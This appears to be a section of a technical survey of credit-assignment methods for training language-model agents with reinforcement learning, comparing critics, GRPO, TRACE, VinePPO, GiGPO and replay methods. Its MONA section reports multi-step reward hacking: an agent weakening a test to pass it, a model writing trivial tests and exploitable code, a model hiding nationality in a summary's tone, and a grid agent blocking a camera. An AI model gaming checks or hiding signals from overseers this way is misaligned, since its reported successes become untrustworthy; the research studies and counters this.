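Predictors that learn from the difference between successive predictions go back to Richard Sutton's 1988 work on temporal-difference learning. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) used such differences to divide up a reward that arrives only at the end. It trains an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and keeps a memory, to predict the final return at every step of finished runs. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. A correction at the end makes up any difference between the predicted total and the actual return, so the new rewards always add up to the true return. The best policy therefore stays the same even when the predictions are poor.

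Good predictions make learning much easier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a division of the return is optimal, meaning that after any step the expected sum of later rewards is zero, exactly when the expected reward at step $t$ is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent can then judge an action by averaging the reward that arrives with it, without waiting for the run to end. This reward, the change in predicted success, is the action's advantage plus the luck in the response to the *previous* action. That luck came before the current choice, so it acts as a baseline.

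A predictor can also learn to ignore the steps that mattered, because the last state of a run often contains everything needed to predict the outcome. The network may then rely on that state alone and give earlier steps no credit. To prevent this, RUDDER's network receives the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves. This problem should be severe for language models, because their state is the whole record of the run.

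The other weakness is that prediction errors can give credit to a step that didn't change the expected return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an ordinary network is prone to such errors because it predicts the return separately from each state. An LSTM carries its memory forward, so successive predictions tend to share the same error, which cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

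In one of the artificial tasks used to test RUDDER, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the return. The right two moves lose 50 points immediately and gain 150 at the end, while any other first two moves gain 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the task faster than all the methods compared with it, including several kinds of reward shaping, and its lead grew as the delay got longer.

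Results on 52 Atari games were less one-sided. PPO, a standard algorithm with a critic, learned faster with RUDDER than without it on 32 games and slower on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. RUDDER helped most on four games, including Bowling, that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards. They restricted the LSTM to stretches of 500 frames and acknowledged that it has trouble with very long sequences.

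### Critics and the reach of credit

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, trains a critic alongside the agent. Training reduces the squared error between the critic's predictions and a target, which can be the result of the run. PPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. GRPO uses the same limit, so the two methods differ mainly in how they compute advantages.

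PPO usually computes them by *generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE. It starts from the one-step change

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is any reward received at step $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. It then adds the changes that follow, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly later changes count towards the credit of earlier steps. With $\gamma = 1$ and the exact predictions, the only change in run 1 is the +0.50 for picking the right file.

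- With $\lambda = 0$, picking the file gets 0.50 and every other step gets zero.
- With $\lambda = 0.9$, printing gets 0.45, reading the test 0.41 and listing the directory 0.36.
- With $\lambda = 1$, all four steps get 0.50.

Only $\lambda = 0$ gives irrelevant steps exactly zero credit in every run. With $\lambda = 1$, the changes telescope to $R - V(s_t)$, which is the credit from the plain policy gradient with the critic's prediction as the baseline.

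Trainers still use high values of $\lambda$ because critics make mistakes. With $\lambda = 0$, those mistakes directly distort the credit, as they did with the flawed predictor. With $\lambda = 1$, they only shift the baseline, so they don't bias the credit. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore reduces noise but increases bias. Pernot and Retault reported large gains at low decision density, but they assumed a critic that makes no mistakes.

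In language models, each token usually counts as a separate action, so a fixed $\lambda$ fades quickly. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the result of a run counts for about 0.00004 of its weight 1,000 tokens earlier. *Length-adaptive* GAE instead sets

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H},$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens in the run. The result then reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. This weight is 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$. A small $\alpha$ therefore relies heavily on the critic, and a large one relies mostly on the actual result.

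### When a critic is worth having

After GRPO's success, most developers of open models stopped using critics, which take extra memory and are hard to train. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same update rule, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. The experiments varied $\alpha$ and the batch size (the number of trajectories per update).

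The experiments covered three settings. In the control tasks, a small network balanced a pendulum or made a simulated runner (HalfCheetah) move forward, and received a reward only at the end. In the mathematics setting, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote single answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal setting, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests scored the final state. The agent took 26 to 30 turns on average, with a limit of 64.

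The table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up with PPO. Wei and colleagues counted differences of up to twice the standard error as ties.

| Setting | PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
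| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | tie at 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | tie from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
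| Terminal agents | not tested | tie at 2,048 | tie at 2,048 |

PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer runs, as one would expect if the noise from sharing one result across all steps grows with the number of steps. But the mathematics and terminal settings differ in much more than length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

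For the terminal agents, the scores below are averages over two benchmarks after 200 updates.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

Each of these scores comes from a single training seed. Wei and colleagues tested every trained agent eight times, and the standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points measure only the variation between tests. Scores might vary more between training runs, which could explain why the two versions of PPO change order between batch sizes of 128 and 512. Still, PPO led in all four comparisons at the smaller sizes, by 2.9 to 5.9 points.

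Using a critic saves computation only when batches are small. PPO with a batch size of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. These figures leave out the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the terminal runs with PPO. Even with all 50 added, PPO would have used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18–29% less computation.

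The gains don't necessarily mean that the critics identified the steps that mattered. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1. In those tasks, most of the benefit of a lightly used critic seems to come from a better baseline.

A second result supports the same conclusion. The critics in the language-model settings received information hidden from the agent, such as the reference solution or the grading tests. This adds no bias as long as the information doesn't depend on the action being judged. In mathematics, such a critic explained 97% of the variation in outcomes at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic that had only the agent's own information, but the agents trained with the two critics differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. These runs used $\alpha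 = 1.5$, so better predictions might matter more when training relies on them more heavily.

### Noise against critic error

A larger batch averages out noise but not the critic's systematic errors. Wei and colleagues express this with two numbers for each method. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 if the average update points in exactly the right direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the update from a single trajectory divided by the squared length of the average update. With $B$ trajectories per batch, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

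$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$, while PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$. With 100 trajectories, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO's update and 0.45 for GRPO's. With 2,000 trajectories, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of about 430. PPO can't exceed 0.8 at any batch size, because more trajectories don't correct the critic's errors.

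In the control tasks, where the true gradient could be estimated from about two million trajectories, the formula's median error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO there, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic reduced accuracy without reducing noise on this measure. Nobody made these measurements for the terminal agents, so the explanation is still an extrapolation for them.

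Trainers can also reduce noise without a critic. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's groups but replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean that changes from token to token. A run gets more weight if its tokens so far have produced large gradients. The method estimates the size of these gradients from the probabilities the model gave the tokens. In tests on reasoning with and without tools, groups of 4 matched the performance of groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens. However, all runs in a group share the same baseline at a given token position, so the credits of a success and a failure there always differ by the full difference in their rewards. The method therefore can't identify a decisive step.

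### TRACE

A critic has to learn from the final scores what progress looks like. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for search agents by using the correct answer, which is available during training. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the correct answer given the record so far. If the agent has found useful evidence, that probability should rise.

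Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls. It is never positive, and it would be zero if the model were certain of the answer. The remaining gap is

$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.1 in training. The value of the state is $V(S_k) = \log(d_0/d_k)$, and the credit of the next call is the change in that value:

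$$\delta_k = \log d_k - \log d_{k+1}.$$

A call that halves the gap gets $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the size of the gap. This favours calls that close most of the gap. In two examples, the log-probability rose by about 3.55, but the call that raised it from −5.12 to −1.57 got a credit of 1.18, while the one that raised it from −10.66 to −7.11 got 0.41.

The credits telescope to

$$\sum_k \delta_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_T},$$

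which depends only on the first and last states. An agent therefore can't increase its total by adding calls that leave the answer no more predictable. If one call makes the answer less likely and another restores it, the loss and the gain cancel. In one successful run, opening a match report earned +5.86 because it named the venue in question, and a later search of the same page for confirmation earned 0.00.

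Useful calls can earn credit even in failed runs. In one failed run, the first three calls earned +1.47, +0.13 and +1.49. The agent then searched the page for a phrase from its own earlier query, found the query itself and mistook it for evidence, and that call received −4.83.

TRACE's credit differs from a usual advantage because it measures changes in how ready a frozen model is to answer now, whereas a critic predicts whether the current agent will eventually succeed. If every run opens the same essential document, an accurate critic gives that step zero, but TRACE gives it positive credit. The frozen model's errors also affect the credit. In another failed run, the agent searched an incomplete page for a surname and the tool returned "No matches". The value fell by 4.05 before the agent's next turn, so the penalty went to the search, although the agent's mistake was concluding from the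 result that nobody had that name.

One-step credit has a practical drawback. A search may only return a list of links, and the answer becomes likely when the agent opens one of them. The opening then gets all the credit and the search gets none. TRACE therefore averages the changes over the next $K$ calls:

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_{u=0}^{K-1} \gamma^u\, \delta_{k+u}}{\sum_{u=0}^{K-1} \gamma^u}.$$

With the settings used in training, $K = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. (Near the end of the run, the average covers only the calls that are left.)

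This loses part of the telescoping property. The total depends on where in the run the progress happened, and a useless call can earn credit by coming shortly before a useful one. In one published example, the agent made several unproductive calls before a reworded search earned +5.44. An unproductive call two turns before that search had a change of −0.14, but the formula for $K = 3$ gives it +1.51. When the average reaches the end of the run, TRACE also adds a term for the final outcome, which further weakens the link between credit and progress.

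Finally, each tool call gets the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times its turn credit. So a redundant call in a successful run still gets credit for the success, as in iStar, and the turn credit only helps to distinguish it from the useful calls.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE | Average of four benchmarks, GRPO | Average of four benchmarks, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.0 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
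| 30 billion parameters | 36.4 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

TRACE scored higher than GRPO on all four benchmarks at both model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Comparisons between versions of TRACE are weaker evidence because each version had only one training run. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests agents on hard questions about a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 32.4 with plain changes in log-probability and 35.5 with the ratio of gaps. Extending credit over a few calls helped, but extending it over the longest span tested lowered the score to 28.9, below that of GRPO without any turn credit.

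Tao and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with short, known answers. A software repair may change several files, and many different repairs can pass the tests, so the probability of one particular repair would be a poor measure of progress.

### How far back credit should reach

Letting credit reach further back gives early steps a share in later success but adds noise. Besides affecting accuracy, a longer reach can teach an agent to prepare for an outcome that is scored as a success but that nobody wanted.

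Suppose a coding agent weakens a failing test at turn 5 and passes it at turn 40. If the predictor is accurate, the predicted score would rise sharply at turn 5, and weakening the test would get most of the credit. Training on more accurate credit would then make the agent learn to cheat sooner, because the score wrongly counts passing the weakened test as success.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent gets a high return by an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary and neither would be enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts the connection between the steps. At each step the agent learns to maximize only

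$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval of the step. Later rewards never reach earlier steps. To let the agent learn plans anyway, the overseer approves steps that seem useful for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge this without observing what the step led to. Weakening the test would then be reinforced only if it looked like a good idea at turn 5.

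This protection works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the cheating, as long as the preparatory step looks less useful than an honest alternative. MONA doesn't prevent the agent from gaining by misleading the overseer within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) took two steps and received the same rewards under both methods. The only difference was whether the second step's reward also reinforced the first step.

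- *Writing tests and code.* The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It was rewarded for the correctness of the tests, but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training it learned to write trivial tests, often all with the same expected output, and code that exploited them. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but MONA's code did better on high-quality tests that the model had not seen. The result held over ten seeds.
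- *Judging loans.* The model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By construction, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and changing only the applicant's nationality sharply reduced its accuracy. With MONA the same change had no effect, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
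- *Camera Dropbox.* A simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ended the episode. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes. MONA taught it to push in one.

The first result depends partly on which tests the overseer rates highly. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the model wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and easy. Lindner replied that the language model rating the tests probably gave more thorough ones higher ratings, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a rater that ignored thoroughness. If trivial and thorough tests got equal approval, MONA would not push the model towards either, and the result would depend on what the model tended to write before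 training.

The source of the approval matters even more. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model finish each run and used its result as the approval. The hidden signals returned because training produced summaries that influenced the frozen model's decisions. Credit assignment methods commonly estimate a step's value from what happens afterwards, and the next section covers those that do so by sampling continuations. In MONA, however, this lets later outcomes affect the reward for earlier steps, which the method was meant to prevent.

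MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. None of their tasks rewards a strategy of this kind, so their experiments don't measure the drawback. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

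In Camera Dropbox, the researchers tested inaccurate approval by adding noise to it. As they added more, the agent needed rewards from more steps ahead to complete the task at all. With rewards from too many steps ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, there was a range in between where it did the task as intended. A developer with a real agent would have to find that range without being able to see which successes were genuine.

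*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later tested approval that a model had learned from data. It first used the original team's released results to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA for agents trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval led to 0.0% and 99.9%. The best agent trained with learned approval never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that rarely manages to push one box into the hole has had little chance to learn the longer hack, which requires two.

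## Credit from alternative continuations

A critic predicts how often the agent will succeed from a given point. A trainer can also measure that rate by returning the agent to that point, having it finish the task several times and counting the successes. The credit for a step is then how much more often the agent succeeds after this step than after the alternatives.

Zhang gives an exact definition. Let $a$ be the action the agent took, $a'$ a replacement drawn from a distribution $q$, and $z$ the situation just before the action. The credit is the contrast

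$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z,\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big],$$

where $\tau^a$ is a run that takes $a$ at that point, and $\rho$ specifies how both runs continue and who scores them. Its value depends on three choices.

- *The replacement action.* In the repair example, picking the right file is worth 1 compared with picking the wrong one. Compared with a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, which picks the right file half the time, it is worth 0.5.
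- *The policy that continues the run.* A more capable agent might notice that it had opened the wrong file and try another, which would shrink the contrast.
- *The restored state.* Both runs must start from the same situation, including anything the agent's record doesn't show, such as the files on disk.

If the replacement comes from the current policy and the same policy finishes both runs, the contrast equals the advantage $A(s,a)$.

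### How many continuations it takes

Suppose a trainer returns to run 1 just before the agent picked the right file and samples eight continuations, of which four succeed on average. The trainer then samples eight more from just after the choice, and all eight succeed. The estimate gives the choice no credit only if the first eight also all succeed, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

Now suppose the trainer branches before and after the printing step. The agent succeeds half the time from either point, so the estimate averages zero. But two sets of eight continuations have the same number of successes only 20% of the time. With $K$ continuations from each point and success probabilities $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$, the variance of the estimate is

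$$\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(1-p_{\text{pre}}) + p_{\text{post}}(1-p_{\text{post}})}{K}.$$

With $K = 8$, the estimated credit for printing has a standard deviation of 0.25. GRPO without standardization gives printing a credit of +0.5 or −0.5, so 16 additional continuations only halve the noise for that one step.

The table shows roughly how many continuations a trainer needs from each point to get the sign of an effect right 95% of the time.

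| Success rate before and after the step | Continuations from each point |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 1.00 (picking the right file) | 5 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 130 |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 540 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 13,500 |

For small effects, halving the effect quadruples the number of continuations needed to detect it. Sampling more continuations sets a tighter limit on how large a step's effect could be, but it can't prove that the effect is exactly zero.

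### Sampling from every step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used this approach to train language models on mathematics. A 2015 algorithm had sampled continuations in the same way, but it needed an environment that could return to an intermediate state, and most reinforcement learning environments can only restart from the beginning. When a model only writes text, the trainer can return to any intermediate state by feeding it the text so far and letting it continue.

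For each reasoning step, VinePPO samples $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

This is the change in predicted success from the previous section, with a measurement instead of the critic's prediction. The measurement is noisy but unbiased for any $K$. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them.

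With the default $K = 9$, a training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, better credit let the larger model reach PPO's best accuracy on competition problems in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller model in about a third.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also used 256 continuations per step to check the critic in PPO. The critic explained 70–90% of the variation in outcomes, which is usually a sign of good training. But for most of training, it was little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. A critic can therefore distinguish easy problems from hard ones and still be poor at ranking the steps within a problem. The same measurements showed that most reasoning steps had little or no advantage, as expected when decision density is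 low.

This procedure takes much more compute with agents. A run of 50 turns has 49 points between turns. Sampling nine continuations from each point, with an average of 25 further turns, would add about as many turns as 220 complete runs. Each continuation also requires running its tool calls.

### PORTool's tree

Wu and colleagues avoid the additional runs by having the training runs share their early steps. In PORTool, the agent first writes eight separate opening steps. At each later step, the trainer makes several copies of every unfinished run and randomly keeps enough to bring the total back to eight. Copies of the same run share a history but can then take different actions. This produces a tree with eight endings, and another language model scores each ending +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, or 0 if the tools couldn't provide an answer.

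A step's score depends on all the runs that pass through it:

$$R(s_t) = G\big(\{\gamma^{T_k - t} R_k + f\}_k\big).$$

Here $R_k$ is the score of run $k$ and $T_k$ is its length. Setting $\gamma = 0.95$ favours shorter runs, and $f$ is a bonus or penalty of at most 0.25 for how well the tool call was formatted and executed. $G$ is either the maximum or the average. PORTool standardizes the score among the alternatives at the same fork, scales it, and adds it to the average GRPO advantage of the runs that pass through the step.

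The choice of $G$ can change which action PORTool prefers. Suppose action A succeeds in one of four runs and action B in three of four. If their best runs score equally, PORTool uses the average and prefers B. Otherwise it uses the maximum. If A's only success takes three further steps and B's quickest takes four, their best scores are 0.86 and 0.81, so PORTool prefers A even though A usually fails. The maximum measures how well an action can turn out when the agent is lucky, which isn't the agent's advantage. However, always using the average did worst in Wu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it hides rare successes when there are only eight endings.

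PORTool's 5.9-point lead over GRPO overstates the benefit of the tree, because the lead shrank to 4.4 points when GRPO also received the formatting reward. With a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters, PORTool scored 46.6% and GRPO with that reward scored 42.8%. Removing the comparison at forks lowered performance substantially, which is better evidence that the comparison helps. The agents took at most six tool-call steps, so eight endings covered much more of the tree than they would in a 50-turn run.

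A trainer with a limited budget can branch only where it seems useful. In *ContextPilot*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026) train agents to delete or summarize old messages to save space. When they sampled ten continuations from uses of each tool, the spread in success rates varied substantially between tools. Their method therefore branches where an edit changes the length of the record most and where the model becomes most uncertain. It gives each saved state the average reward of the runs that continue from it, then compares this average with those of all saved states for the same question, including states with different histories. A harmless edit made in a promising position can therefore get positive credit.

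### Grouping runs that reach the same state

Some comparisons are available without any branching, because separate runs often pass through the same state. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use them in GiGPO. After eight ordinary runs at a task, the trainer looks for identical environment states, such as the same web page or the same room, and groups the actions taken there. Each action gets the discounted reward that followed it, $R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, and a step advantage

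$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(\text{group})}{F},$$

where $F$ is the group's standard deviation or simply 1. The total credit is the usual advantage of the run plus $A^S_t$.

In one example, an agent reaches the same page of WebShop search results in two runs. In the first run, it clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, and clicks and buys the first item. In the second run, it clicks "Next Page" and never finds the product. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a purchase one step after the right click, the returns are 0.95 for clicking the first item, 0.86 for the second and 0 for "Next Page". This order is sensible, but clicking the wrong item still gets a credit of +0.26, because the agent recovered and there are only three actions to compare.

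The grouping adds about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. With $F = 1$, GiGPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.1% on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 points on ALFWorld and 9.1 points on WebShop. These results are averages over three seeds.

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred more than once, partly because untrained agents wander in circles. Late in training, most same-state groups contained six to eight steps, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that all eight runs were behaving alike. If the runs also took the same action, any difference in their returns was due to luck. When no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. A coding agent that edits files and reads long outputs may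 rarely return to exactly the same state. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, but did not test this.

Two agents can also reach the same state with different histories. Suppose both reach the same search page, but only one has already read that the first item fits the request. That agent clicks the item and buys it, while the other moves on and fails. GiGPO then credits the click for a success that the earlier reading made possible. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) makes this objection to grouping by repeated states, since the decisions compared may follow different amounts of progress.

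GiGPO's successor, HGPO, addresses the mismatch. As *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains, comparisons are most accurate between steps that share both the current state and the whole history. HGPO therefore puts each step in several groups that require different amounts of the history to match, and combines the advantages from these groups using adaptive weights. This is meant to reduce the bias from different histories without relying only on the small groups that match completely.

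Even a complete match can mislead when there are few runs. Suppose both successful repairs printed the working directory and neither failed repair did. All four runs match before the printing step, so printing gets a step advantage of +0.5 with $F = 1$. After printing, both remaining runs pick the right file and succeed, so that choice gets zero and the irrelevant printing step gets all the step-level credit. Fresh continuations would not share this coincidence, since the agent would succeed about half the time whether it continued from just before or just after the printing step.

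### What restoring the state guarantees

Zhang states two propositions about when such comparisons measure the effect of an action. In the first, the trainer restores the same state before each action and finishes both runs in the same way. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Using the same random numbers in both runs can change the variance but not the average.

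The second proposition is that, without restoration or further assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from the text of past runs even whether an action helps or harms. The proof is an example in which a hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the recorded text is always the same, the agent's action equals $Z$, and every run succeeds.

For example, suppose an agent sees a screenshot that the log doesn't store. It restarts a server if the screenshot shows an error and leaves the server alone otherwise. The table shows two possible worlds that would produce the same log.

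| Screenshot | What the agent does | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Restarts; succeeds | Leaving it alone would fail | Leaving it alone would succeed |
| No error | Leaves it alone; succeeds | Restarting would succeed | Restarting would fail |

In world A, restarting raises the chance of success by 1 when there is an error and by 0 otherwise, so its average effect is +1/2. In world B, the corresponding effects are 0 and −1, so the average is −1/2. Collecting more logs would not distinguish the two worlds, but returning to each situation and trying the other action would.

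Comparisons between past runs can still work, provided that both actions were taken in the matched state and nothing outside that state influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. The search-page example violates the second condition because GiGPO's state leaves out the history that the agent read.

Restoring a state also means different things in different systems. Feeding the text back to a model may not reproduce its exact internal state, and it does not restore files or databases that the model's tools have changed. Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much their results vary. If those results differ as much as the results of different actions do, the measured credit is mostly noise.

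### Replaying only selected turns

Restoring an environment at every turn is costly, so *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* replays only a few. Its method, PROVER, has three stages:

1. *Propose.* In groups where one to three of eight runs succeed, a language model compares the shortest successful run with the failures. It picks a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
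2. *Verify.* The trainer restores the environment just before and just after the segment and samples eight continuations from each point. The difference in success rates is the estimated credit, $\hat\Delta$.
3. *Credit.* If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Discarding negative estimates introduces a bias, which the paper acknowledges. If the judge proposed the printing step and the agent succeeded half the time whether it continued from before or after that step, the estimate would be positive 40% of the time. The average bonus would be about 0.10, compared with 0.50 for picking the right file. The estimate also covers the whole segment, so a useless turn in a useful segment gets the same bonus as the other turns.

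Two controls help explain where PROVER's gains come from. The first, budget-matched GRPO, uses the same number of additional runs as PROVER to enlarge its ordinary groups. The second keeps PROVER's replays but picks segments at random. The table shows scores for a 4-billion-parameter model. SearchQA is a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
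|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| Budget-matched GRPO | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 59.9 |
| PROVER, random segments | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

Neither more runs nor replays of random segments improved the average. On SearchQA, only 19.5% of the random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of those the judge picked, although the random ones were twice as long. Good proposals therefore seem essential. The comparison doesn't show how much verification adds, because no version rewarded the judge's segments without replaying them. The researchers tested each trained agent three times, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs.

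Selective replay increased the number of tokens the agent generated per update by 2.4% on ALFWorld, 11.6% on WebShop and 16.8% on SearchQA. Time per update rose by a larger percentage, from 3.39 to 3.73 minutes on ALFWorld and from 1.39 to 2.25 minutes on SearchQA. The judge cost between 4 and 11 cents per update. A method that divided every eligible successful run into three equal parts and replayed from the boundaries was slower and averaged 60.6. With a 2-billion-parameter model, that method averaged 50.5, compared with 54.1 for GRPO and 59.4 for PROVER.

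### Replaying with the same luck

Much of the noise in these estimates comes from choices the agent makes after the step in question. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel et al., 2026) reduces this noise by reusing the random numbers from the original run. A language model can sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. If the tools always give the same response to the same call, these random numbers determine the whole run.

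Their method, TWICE, draws an alternative turn with new random numbers, executes it, and finishes the run with the original numbers. It indexes the numbers by turn, line and position, so an alternative of a different length doesn't shift the numbers for later turns. TWICE takes the difference in reward between the original run and this "twin" as the credit, scales it, and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

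Suppose the twin of run 1 doesn't print the working directory. If printing barely changes the probabilities of what follows, the same random numbers lead the agent to the same file. Both runs succeed, so printing gets exactly zero credit. With new random numbers, the second run would fail half the time, and printing would get a credit of +1 in those cases.

The twin is still an ordinary sample from the policy, so the average credit remains the advantage. Its variance becomes

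$$\text{Var}(D) = (1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(D_{\text{independent}}),$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. In tests on search agents, $\rho$ averaged 0.57. It was 0.72 for steps with almost no effect and 0.21 for steps with a large one, so the method reduces noise most where irrelevant steps would otherwise cause it.

Sharing luck can also make small effects much easier to detect. In the ideal case, a helpful step never does worse than its twin, so a single pair with different outcomes shows which step is better. For an effect of 0.01, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing such a difference, compared with the 13,500 independent pairs in the earlier table. The number of pairs needed grows like $1/\Delta$ instead of $1/\Delta^2$. In practice, 7% of the pairs used in training pointed in the wrong direction, compared with 22% with independent continuations.

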